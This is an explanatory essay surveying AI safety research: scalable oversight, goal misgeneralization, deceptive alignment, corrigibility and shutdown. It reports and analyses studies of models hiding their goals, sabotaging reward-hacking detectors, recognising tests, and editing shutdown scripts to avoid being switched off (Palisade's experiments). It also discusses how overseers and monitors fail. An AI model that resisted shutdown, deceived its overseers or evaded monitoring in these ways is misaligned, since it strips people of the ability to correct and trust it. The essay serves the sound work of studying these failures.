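The first large result came in 2017 from a team at OpenAI and DeepMind that included Christiano and Amodei. People watched pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent trained on its predicted rewards. Earlier systems had learned from human ratings, but only on much simpler tasks. The team's agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movements while people judged less than 1 per cent of their interactions with the environment. One simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

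"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used reward prediction much as Concrete Problems had described it, with a smaller share of labels than the proposed 10 per cent. It showed that an agent can learn a complex behaviour from few human evaluations. It did much less to help an overseer who lacks the knowledge to evaluate correctly. In one task, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have rewarded the same behaviour.

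In 2018, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* set out a research programme based on the method. The first of its two parts was learning a reward function from the user's feedback. Developers later made human comparisons a standard part of training chatbots.

### Debate and weaker overseers

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* as a way to help an overseer who knows less. Two systems argue for different answers, and a person decides which is right. Each system has a reason to point out what the other is hiding. For instance, if one system had plagiarised a novel, its opponent could name the original.

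Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two copies of a strong language model read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The judge had not read the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate, and weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. The judges had plenty of opportunities to evaluate but lacked information, so the experiment addresses the case where the overseer knows less.

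But the researchers created that shortage by withholding a text, and the debaters could fix it by quoting the text. A judge who has all the information but can't follow the reasoning has a different problem. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared the two cases. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate worked better than letting the judge answer alone. When the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model, the results were mixed. There is therefore better evidence that debate can pass on facts than that it can make up for a judge's lack of ability.

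Engels and colleagues (2025), including Max Tegmark, who co-wrote the FLI priorities document, estimated how well weaker systems could oversee stronger ones in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a stronger one, which then checks the next. The figures below are for a final system 400 points above the first overseer on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. A chess player with that disadvantage can expect about one point from 11 games.

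| Game | Estimated chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The chances fell further for stronger systems. These are estimates from fitted curves, and a different set of games might give different numbers. Even so, a method that fails about half the time in its best case is far from the guarantee of "zero significant mistakes" that Taylor and colleagues wanted. In all these experiments, the researchers could score the overseers because they knew the right answer, a check that an overseer in real use doesn't have.

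The investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face read the agents' written reasoning, which is close to Taylor's suggestion of showing the overseer an agent's thoughts. This worked as well as it did because the agents wrote much of their reasoning in ordinary language. But the agents had exchanged more messages than a person could easily read, so the investigators were short of time as well as knowledge.

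## Unfamiliar situations, learned goals and deception

People train and test a system under one set of conditions and then use it under others. Amodei and colleagues discuss this problem as distributional shift. A robot that learned to use a harsh cleaning product on factory floors may do a lot of damage with it in an office. It may also try to wash an office dog with soap if it has never seen a dog before.

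"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two aims for systems facing unfamiliar inputs. The system should often perform well on them, and when it performs badly it should detect this, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. The second aim matters because learned systems tend to report high confidence even when they are wrong. Some of the team behind the paper had seen this in speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which made confident errors on noisy speech. If a wrong medical diagnosis comes with high confidence, nobody passes it to a doctor for a second look. A safety check can also fail without warning if it relies on a learned component, such as a vision system that confirms that a route is clear.

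### Learning about factories from offices

Statisticians have a standard method for one version of the problem, called *importance weighting*. Let p₀ be the distribution of inputs in training and p* the distribution in use. The method assumes *covariate shift*, in which some inputs x become more or less common but the right answer y for any given input stays the same, so p₀(y | x) = p*(y | x). Designers can then weight each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x) to estimate how well the system will do in use.

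Suppose a cleaning robot learns from 1,000 labelled scenes, of which 10 come from factories and the rest from offices, and its owners then use it where half the scenes are factories. Weighting the training scenes to match gives each factory scene a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50 and each office scene a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.5. If the robot misjudges four factory scenes and no office scenes, its plain error rate is 0.4 per cent and its weighted error rate is 20 per cent. The weighted rate is the better forecast, but it depends almost entirely on ten scenes, and one more factory mistake would have raised it to 25 per cent.

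The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how much the weighted data are worth:

1,000² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.505²) ≈ 40

The 1,000 scenes are therefore worth only about 40 equally weighted ones. If the training set had included one factory scene instead of ten, it would have been worth about four. Amodei and colleagues note that such estimates have very large, or even infinite, variance unless the two distributions are close.

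They were more worried about the assumption of covariate shift, that the same input has the same right answer in the old and new settings, because nobody can test it without labels from the new setting. A cup of cold coffee may be rubbish in one office and somebody's drink in another, even if the two pictures are identical, and reweighting the old examples can't detect that difference.

*Partially specified models* make assumptions about some aspects of the data and leave the rest open. Economists had developed many of them. Suppose a cleaning robot takes two minutes per mess plus a delay, and its designers assume only that the delay averages zero however many messes there are. They can then estimate the two minutes per mess from offices with one to five messes and apply it to a factory floor with 50, without describing how the delays vary. The forecast still fails if the robot slows down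 after 20 messes, because the part of the model they specified is then wrong.

A related approach estimates only how often a model makes mistakes, using unlabelled data from the new setting. Suppose two detectors decide whether objects are rubbish, both are right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². If they agree on 82 per cent of objects in offices, each is right 90 per cent of the time. If they agree on only 58 per cent in a factory, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and the robot should probably stop and ask. This could work even where the new inputs look nothing like the old ones, since the method then only has to show that the error rate is high. But if dust misled both detectors about the same objects, they would agree more often and the method would underestimate their error rate.

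Designers can also train a system on several different distributions and hope that it works on a new one. When a system detects that it is in an unfamiliar situation, asking a person may take too long, or it may be unclear what to ask. An agent can also move closer to a speaker it can't hear, try a dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting first, or practise on accented speech. Amodei and colleagues thought this kind of response was mostly unexplored. As a first experiment, they proposed training a speech recogniser on a standard dataset so that its stated confidence would remain accurate on noisy and accented recordings.

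### Ambiguous training data and odd sandwiches

MIRI calls the problem *inductive ambiguity identification*, and Taylor and colleagues say the underlying technical challenge is the same. They start from the training data and ask whether the examples are enough to settle a new case. In a story they call a parable, the US Army trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it did suspiciously well. The Soviet tanks had all been photographed on sunny days and the American ones on cloudy days, so the network had learned to measure brightness. Tom Dietterich told them about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a classifier identified bugs on microscope slides by the size of the bubbles in the slides, which depended on the day each slide was made.

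A better learner would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks under cloud, and would refer such cases to a person. "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning is a method for doing this. Taylor's talk, which MIRI posted in 2017, presents it as a game. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses, one of which is true. For each new input, it either gives an answer, and loses if the answer is off by more than ε, or flags the input as ambiguous, and a person labels it. The learner keeps the hypotheses that have done well so far and answers only when they all agree to within ε.

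In the tank example, one hypothesis might be that the user cares about the type of tank, and another that the user cares about brightness. These predict different labels for an American tank in sunshine, so the learner asks the user, and the reply eliminates one of them. If there are eight hypotheses and the labels contain no randomness, each question eliminates at least one, so the learner asks at most seven questions and never gives a wrong answer.

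The KWIK guarantee is stronger than anything importance weighting offers, but it requires one of the hypotheses to be true, and researchers had efficient KWIK methods only for simple cases, such as small sets of hypotheses. Suppose the user cares whether a tank has a crew, but none of the hypotheses involves crews. The hypotheses that still fit the data may then agree on a wrong answer, which the learner will give without querying the user.

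Taylor was trying to relax that requirement. In her version the system has a prior distribution Q over the possible rules, and the true distribution P is something else. She assumes only that Q contains a *grain of truth*, meaning that Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k for every rule f. It follows that for any harm L(f) that is never negative,

Σ P(f)·L(f) ≤ k · Σ Q(f)·L(f).

If the system keeps its own estimate of the risk of disaster below one in a million, the true risk is below k in a million. This bound has the same form as the one for quantilizers. It is useful only if k is small, which would be hard to establish for a system that acts in the real world. Taylor described the early results as somewhat promising.

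Conservative concepts, which exclude oddities such as the tiny screwdriver, are meant for unfamiliar cases that a system generates itself, rather than ones it encounters, as a robot on a factory floor might. For example, a system that searches through possible sandwiches may settle on a toxic one. The more widely it searches, the more often it will find things unlike any of its training examples. In the talk, Taylor suggests biasing the system towards rejection, so that it turns down some good sandwiches to avoid accepting a poisonous one. This doesn't require anyone to answer questions. The drawback is that the system may reject unusual solutions where they are the valuable ones, as they might be in a search for new drugs.

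### Goals that outlive a model of the world

The 2014 agenda's problem of ontology identification can arise even when the input is familiar. Suppose the agent in Soares and Fallenstein's diamond example first models the world as atoms and later adopts a model based on quantum physics. The diamond on the table looks the same, but the agent now needs a way to find carbon atoms in a model that may not represent them as separate objects. The agenda cites 2011 work by Peter de Blanc suggesting that agents will need an explicit mechanism for such changes. Reweighting the old examples wouldn't help, because their labels are in the terms of the old model.

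The Future of Life Institute's survey, which used the example of an AI that finds no souls, extends the question to whether designers can safely state more realistic goals in terms of people rather than arrangements of atoms. Developers of language models mostly do this already, since they describe what they want in ordinary words. That makes the problem seem less urgent than it did in 2014, but it doesn't settle what those words should refer to once a system has a different model of the world from the people who wrote them.

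A passage in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* falls between distributional shift and this problem. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark asked how learned versions of human concepts would carry over, or fail to carry over, to "radically new contexts". They shared the concern of Amodei's team about inputs unlike the training data, but like MIRI they had in mind very general systems and the concepts that such systems' goals might depend on. They wanted researchers to concentrate on the mistakes that would be most harmful in those systems. If a system could learn even some concepts reliably, designers might use them to define its tasks and limits. They noted that there had been little work on this.

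### Confusion and competence

A system can fail in an unfamiliar situation because it is confused, or because it competently pursues something its designers didn't intend. Suppose a robot earns a point for each piece of rubbish it puts in the bin, and in every training office the bin stands beside the door. The robot then moves to an office with the bin in a far corner. If it is confused, it might mistake a plant pot for the bin or drop rubbish on the way. But it might instead recognise the bin, collect all the rubbish, and pile it beside the door. In that case, the robot has a *learned goal* that differs from the objective its designers trained it on.

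The distinction matters because most of the remedies above depend on detecting signs of uncertainty. The robot that piles up rubbish by the door may show none, since it is right about where everything is. It can also do more harm than a confused robot because it pursues the wrong goal skillfully.

The classification in Concrete Problems doesn't cover this robot. The paper defines distributional shift as a failure in which the objective is correct and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. Here the objective and the relevant beliefs are both correct. The paper comes closest to covering this case in its footnote on sub-agents that don't serve the goals of the agent above them.

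Taylor and colleagues describe the difficulty more directly: they find it hard to see how anyone could be confident that a system is learning our true goals rather than "a superficially similar set of goals" that differ in cases nobody has discovered yet. But they use this point to motivate human imitation, and none of their eight topics is about finding out which goal a trained system has. Ambiguity identification might prevent some of these failures. "Put rubbish in the bin" and "take rubbish to the door" both fit the training data. A KWIK learner that considered both would ask about the first office where they differ, but a robot that had already settled on taking rubbish to the door would have no reason to ask.

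MIRI's earlier agenda touches on the subject through its example of contraception, in which people don't share the aim that evolution selected them for. But Soares and Fallenstein didn't discuss how training might produce the wrong goal. The FLI survey says that a system's preferences "might be intended by the designer or not", and that they might be temporary or depend on context. This describes the possibility accurately, but the only project that would investigate it comes much later, in a passage on deception.

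### Learned goals after 2016

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues developed a theory of such failures in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). One of the five authors, Scott Garrabrant, was a MIRI researcher. They consider a training process that searches for a high-scoring system and finds one that itself searches for ways to reach some goal. They call the match between the training objective and what people want *outer alignment*, and the match between the learned goal and the training objective *inner alignment*. Training rewards only behaviour, so it can't distinguish between goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training example. If "door" is easier to learn than "bin", the robot may well learn "door".

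Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the effect experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, and during training it always put the coin at the far right. The researchers then tested the agents with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles skilfully, but they headed for the right-hand end and collected the coin mainly when it was in their way.

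This is evidence of competence because confused agents would have run into the monsters. It is weaker evidence of a goal, since a habit of moving right could produce the same result. Langosco and colleagues anticipated this by counting a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent's behaviour in the new setting is better explained as pursuing some reward than as a fixed set of reactions.

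In another of their games, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so it made sense to collect every one. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. It had to find its way to each new key, so "goal" seems a more natural word for this than "reflex".

The CoinRun agents improved considerably when the researchers moved the coin in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels. Training on varied data, one of the remedies in Concrete Problems, can therefore help when an agent learns the wrong goal, as well as when an unfamiliar situation confuses it. But designers have to know what to vary, and the CoinRun researchers knew because they had created the coincidence themselves.

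Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind collected more cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following a partner that knew the order. When paired with a partner that took the wrong order, the agent kept following it and losing points. In another case, the researchers gave a language model worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks for the missing values before answering. When given a sum with nothing missing, it still asked an unnecessary question, such as what the number 6 was. Neither failure needed a faulty reward or a highly capable system, so researchers could have run such experiments on the systems of 2016 or soon after. Omitting this problem was therefore a gap in *Concrete Problems* by the paper's own standard of readiness for experiment.

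### Reasons to deceive

None of these agents hid anything. Hubinger and colleagues argued that three conditions must hold for a system with an unintended goal to have a reason to hide that goal. The goal must concern what happens after the current training step, the system must understand that training will change it if it misbehaves, and it must expect that threat to end at some point.

Suppose the robot whose learned goal is to put rubbish by the door works 100 shifts, and its designers watch only the first three. If it uses the door on the first shift, they retrain it, and it achieves its goal once. If it uses the bin for the first three shifts, the designers see perfect behaviour, and it can then switch to the door and achieve its goal 97 times. Hubinger and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

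The documents of 2014 to 2016 differ widely on deception. The FLI survey has a short passage on it, which imagines a superintelligent system in a well-designed container. People will eventually want to use the system, and it may disguise itself to gain their trust. The survey concludes that people need enough insight into the system's thinking to notice when it first thinks of deceiving them, and that transparency may matter even more than containment. It suggests studying how easily people could read the beliefs and goals of different kinds of AI from outside. The shorter priorities document recommends containers but does not mention deception.

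Amodei and colleagues devote one sentence to agents that see through trip wires. They list transparency among related problems that other researchers were working on, so their own agenda includes no method for detecting deception.

Both of MIRI's agendas treat deception as a central problem. Soares and Fallenstein argue that most goals would give a superintelligent agent an incentive to deceive its operators. They expect simple penalties for deception to fail, because the agent would look for behaviour that misleads people without meeting the technical definition of deception. They want agents that have no incentive to deceive, not just agents whose attempts to deceive fail. Taylor and colleagues add that a system that knows its objective function is flawed has a reason to hide the flaw, because it is unlikely to achieve its current objective if people give it a new one. Two of their topics,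 informed oversight and averting instrumental incentives, are partly about deception.

In these arguments, the flaw is usually that the programmers specified the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues showed how the same motive could arise even when the programmers had specified the right objective. MIRI's analysis of the motive applies to this case with little change, but it did not explain how training might produce the goal behind that motive.

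### Cheating that spread

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question of how a habit of cheating carries over from training. Anthropic had already studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues including Hubinger published in November 2025.

The researchers started with a pretrained language model and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as a command that makes a test program exit early and report success. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these cheats worked on them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training its scores rose on all the researchers' tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, although nobody had trained it on them.

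When the researchers asked the model about its goals, it planned in its reasoning to appear aligned while hiding other aims in about half of its responses. In one example, it reasoned that its real goal was to break into Anthropic's servers, then answered that it wanted to be helpful. The researchers also had it work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of attempts.

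Standard safety training with human feedback only partly corrected this. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled the safety training but continued to misbehave in many tasks where it acted as an agent. This is a case of distributional shift in safety training, and a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the remaining misbehavior.

As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It cheated as much as before, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward was the same in both versions, so the reward alone can't explain what the model learned. This supports distinguishing a training objective from a learned goal, which the lists of 2014 to 2016 mostly did not do.

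The experiment supports only limited conclusions about ordinary models, because the researchers had taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks where cheating would succeed. They also thought the resulting models were not dangerous, because normal safety tests could still detect the misbehaviour.

### Models that recognise a test

Such tests are less reliable if a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about a set of principles against covert action, which meant deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to the task. For instance, a model might read that it won't be released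 if it does too well in chemistry, and then deliberately get some chemistry questions wrong.

The team used 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks and included more than 180 test environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. If these results are taken at face value, the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations.

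But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation looked like a test. In one experimental run, this *evaluation awareness* rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. When the researchers intervened directly on the reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if led to believe that they were in a test, and more if led to believe that they weren't. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from better recognition of tests. The written reasoning may also understate how often models recognised tests, since a model can do so without writing it down.

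Taylor and colleagues had anticipated the general difficulty, writing that a solution is unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system's "ignorance of a certain discoverable fact". Whether a situation is a test is such a fact. Amodei's team made a similar point about trip wires but expected it to apply only to a "sufficiently capable agent". The models of 2025 could already sometimes recognize a test, and they were much weaker than those of late 2026.

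### Whether to call these goals

Some researchers doubt that such results show goals at all. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared research on AI scheming with the ape-language research of the 1970s. The ape researchers wanted to find language in chimpanzees and read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues saw the same faults in studies of scheming: few control conditions, weak theory, and a habit of describing models in words that imply human motives.

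Their paper came out before the two studies above, which address part of the complaint. Both studies report rates instead of anecdotes, and both include comparisons that change one thing at a time. Anthropic varied the instruction about cheating, and Apollo varied the belief about being tested. Both studies still rely heavily on what models write about their own reasons.

Another objection is that the models are playing a part. Murray Shanahan, who had given feedback on the FLI priorities document, made this case with Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). A language model has learned from a huge number of stories, including many about deceitful machines, and can continue a conversation in the voice of such a character. On this view, the reasoning about breaking into servers need not come from any aim the model has outside the role. Shanahan and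 his co-authors add that role play can still do real harm, for example if a model playing a dangerous character can send emails or use other tools.

Role play explains particularly well why permission to cheat made so much difference in Anthropic's results. Cheating may have taught the model that it was the sort of character who breaks rules, and permission would remove that lesson because the model would no longer be breaking any. Permission shouldn't have mattered so much if cheating had given the model a settled goal of harming its developers. The model's good behaviour in conversation also fits a role that depends on context, though it fits deliberate concealment too.

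Taylor and colleagues' definition of a goal requires only that a system optimise some objective function, so it avoids the question of sincerity. The key-collecting agent plausibly meets this definition, because a preference for keys predicts what the agent does in levels it has never seen. The evidence that Anthropic's model meets it is weaker. To show that the model does, researchers would have to name an objective in advance and find that it predicts the model's behaviour across conversations, programming tasks and settings unlike either.

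## Shutdown, correction and the incentive to resist them

A system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death. Suppose a cleaning robot earns a point per mess, clears 20 messes an hour and has six hours of work left. Its expected score is 120. If there is one chance in ten that somebody is about to switch it off for the day, its expected score falls to 108. If it spends a quarter of an hour locking the cupboard that contains the switch, it loses 5 points but can expect 115, so a robot that maximises its score will lock the cupboard.

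Staying switched on helps an agent achieve almost any goal, which makes it a typical *instrumental incentive*. Steve Omohundro presented the argument in a 2007 talk, and Nick Bostrom developed it in a 2012 article and in *Superintelligence*. In Taylor and colleagues' summary of Omohundro's version, most goals give an agent reason to prevent others from redirecting it, avoid destruction, use resources more efficiently, acquire more of them, and improve its own cognitive abilities.

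### The premises

The argument about shutdown has four premises:

- The system chooses whichever actions best serve a fixed goal.
- It can serve that goal better by staying in operation than by stopping.
- It understands that people may stop it, and it can do something to make that less likely.
- Nothing in the goal counts against doing so by as much as the system would gain.

If all four premises hold, the system will resist shutdown whatever its task is. The second premise fails for a few goals, such as a task that is over in a second. Whether the third holds depends on the system's ability. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Corrigibility* that a simple agent is easy to stop at the press of a button. This becomes difficult when an agent can think of disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating its programmers or building other agents that have no button.

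Critics most often dispute the first premise. Soares and colleagues' argument is about agents that maximise expected utility, and a trained system may not be one. It might follow a large collection of habits. Or it might plan well but care about properties of the plan, such as whether its user would approve, so that being switched off would not thwart its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky has replied that systems built from shallow habits probably won't become better than people at difficult research, such as alignment research. The dispute is therefore partly about which kinds of system can do the most demanding work, which the argument alone can't settle.

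The same premises give an agent a reason to resist changes to its goal, since a new goal will usually look worse by the standard of the old one.

### How the four lists treat shutdown

MIRI made the problem a main heading twice. In 2014 the heading was "error-tolerant agent designs", one of three groups of problems. Soares and Fallenstein thought mistakes in early systems were inevitable, so designers would need to correct them. They also thought people could not hand this work over to a capable AI, because an AI with reasons to manipulate its programmers could not safely be trusted with any research problem, especially this one. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues treated corrigibility as part of "averting instrumental incentives". They hoped for a general method that would remove many such incentives at once, including unforeseen ones.

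*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, the FLI priorities document, gives the subject a paragraph in its section on control and calls work on it "tractable and useful". It cites MIRI's "Corrigibility" on designing suitable utility functions and three works by Bill Hibbard on broader theoretical frameworks. It also proposes experiments on simple systems that try to acquire resources or make their surroundings more convenient for themselves.

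Concrete Problems covers shutdown only briefly, in its discussion of side effects. Amodei and colleagues mention that a system that works out what people want might also let them switch it off, and add in parentheses that shutdown is "an interesting problem in its own right". They cite "The Off-Switch" (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, and "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), in which Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong ask how people can repeatedly interrupt a reinforcement learner without teaching it to avoid interruptions. The 170 references in Concrete Problems include Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010) but not MIRI's "Corrigibility". MIRI still had an indirect influence, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit its shutdown problem as their inspiration.

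This brief treatment leaves a gap because some of the remedies in Concrete Problems assume that people can stop the agent. A trip wire, for example, is useful only if the agent stops when someone responds to the alarm. That assumption is safe for an office robot, but Concrete Problems sought an approach that would remain relevant as systems became more powerful.

### What corrigibility requires

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates, and preferably helps with, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. The agent must also not manipulate or deceive them. It must repair safety measures that break, or at least report the breakage, and make sure that any agents it builds are corrigible too.

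Like the 2014 agenda, their paper rejects adding penalties to an agent that still has reasons to behave badly. They compare this to installing a cooling unit in a toaster to stop it from burning bread.

"Corrigibility" studies a simplified case that is not meant as a blueprint for real shutdown buttons. An agent acts once, the programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The programmers have one utility function, U_N, for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function.

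The obvious combination scores the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and gives it a fixed number of points for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose normal work is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50 per cent chance of pressing the button. The agent can give up 1 point of work to either cut that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. The table shows the points it can expect.

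| Points for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press unlikely | Make a press likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 15 | 12.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 |

An agent that values shutting down too little interferes with its shutdown button, and one that values it too much tries to get somebody to press the button, perhaps by doing something alarming. The agent leaves the button alone when it values shutting down and pursuing its normal goal about equally, but that balance doesn't last. For example, an agent that wins a lottery can suddenly achieve much more of its normal goal, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown.

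### Utility indifference and its defects

Armstrong had proposed keeping the two outcomes in balance. In his motivating scenario, a person sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. This gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to remove that reason by making the AI indifferent to the explosion.

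In Soares and colleagues' version of *utility indifference*, the agent receives U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S + f(a) if somebody does, where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

The first term compensates the agent for the work it would have done, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. So for any given action, the agent values a press exactly as much as no press. If the agent wins the lottery, the compensation rises too. With both terms in place, giving up a point to influence the button only leaves the agent a point worse off. The agent does shut down once somebody presses the button.

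But the agent has no reason to preserve its shutdown behaviour. Suppose it is writing software for the cranes on a building site, and normal work is worth 10 points. Making the cranes respond to the shutdown button would reduce that by 0.01, and U_S deducts 1,000 points if they keep moving after a shutdown. Because f compensates for the whole deduction, the agent expects 9.99 points with the stop function and 10 without it, so it leaves the function out. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but his agent acts as if it had false beliefs and may take bad gambles.

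The second defect is that, before the button is pressed or left alone, the agent behaves as though it knew that nobody would press it. Suppose a coin toss will give it 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, an unpressed button implies that the coin came up heads, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing damage whenever the outcome is disappointing, so that people will shut it down in those cases.

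Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, but they expected the crane problem to be harder because it follows from the compensation itself. They also had no good definition of shutting down. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped every machine at once, but taking the building down safely could keep parts of the agent running for days. They concluded that the problem was "wide-open" and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

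In 2016 Taylor and colleagues drew three requirements from these defects. They wanted an agent that has no reason to cause or prevent a change of goal, has a reason to preserve its ability to change goals, and holds reasonable beliefs about what triggers the change. They knew of no design that met all three.

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes building an AI that wants to be shut down. If the AI can reach its own off-button, it will press the button and do nothing else, so an AI that learned to escape human control would shut itself down instead of causing harm. An AI that can't reach the button has an incentive to get people to press it (bottom row of the table). Soares and colleagues raised this objection, and Goldstein argues that it is less serious than it looks.

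### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried to give a robot a positive reason to accept shutdown. In their *off-switch game*, the robot's payoff is a person's benefit from some action, but the robot is unsure what that benefit would be. It can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or defer to the person, who either lets it proceed or switches it off.

Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person who can switch the robot off knows which. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot defers, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot should therefore leave the off-switch working, because the person's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

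This holds for any beliefs the robot might have about the benefit U, because

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of deferring to a person who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the value of acting or switching off, whichever is higher. The advantage of deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and real people make mistakes. The last column below gives the error rate at which deferring stops being the robot's best choice, assuming the person is equally likely to misjudge good and bad actions.

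| Robot's probability that the action is good | Acting | Deferring to a person who never errs | Error rate at which deferring stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

MIRI's reply concerns the bottom of the table. Taylor and colleagues accept that a system's uncertainty about its goal could make it careful with its operators, but say this only counteracts the bad incentives without removing them. A system that became confident that people ultimately value the sensation of pleasure might gather resources to put as many people as possible on opiates, and would then resist anyone who tried to stop it. Soares and colleagues had used a similar example in 2015, before the game existed.

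A robot that doesn't know what people want can learn by watching them, but once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to let them decide. MIRI later called this the problem of *fully updated deference*. According to *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI directed the argument at Stuart Russell's research group in Berkeley. The post describes a hypothetical AI that really is trying to satisfy human preferences and decides to fill the universe with paper clips in people's favourite colour.

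Defenders of the approach can answer that a robot that has learned correctly does no harm by ceasing to defer, so designers should concentrate on making it learn correctly. The danger is a robot that is certain and wrong. Suppose its designers made it consider only values of +5 and +10 for an action that is worth −20. When the person reaches for the switch, the robot can only conclude that the person is making a mistake. MIRI wanted corrigibility as a safeguard for cases where designers had failed to make the robot learn correctly, and the game doesn't provide one. The game does show that a robot can have a reason to accept correction without a bonus for shutting down. Utility indifference could not give it such a reason.

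### Language models and the shutdown script

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models would let themselves be shut down. Each model worked through simple maths problems on a computer. After the third problem, a message warned that asking for the next one would run a script to shut the computer down. The model could edit the script.

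OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with an explicit instruction to allow it. With the same instruction, codex-mini sabotaged the script in 12 runs and o4-mini in one. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade later tested more models for "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" and reported sabotage rates of up to 97 per cent, even when the models were told not to interfere.

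Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suggested a less alarming explanation in July 2025. The prompt gave the models conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from finishing. In its written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the problems as its main task. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and o4-mini all stopped resisting.

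Their result counts against a settled drive for self-preservation, but the classic argument never required one. A model that disables a script so it can finish its maths problems is doing roughly what Omohundro predicted. The premise of a fixed goal doesn't fit, since one sentence in the prompt was enough to change the behaviour.

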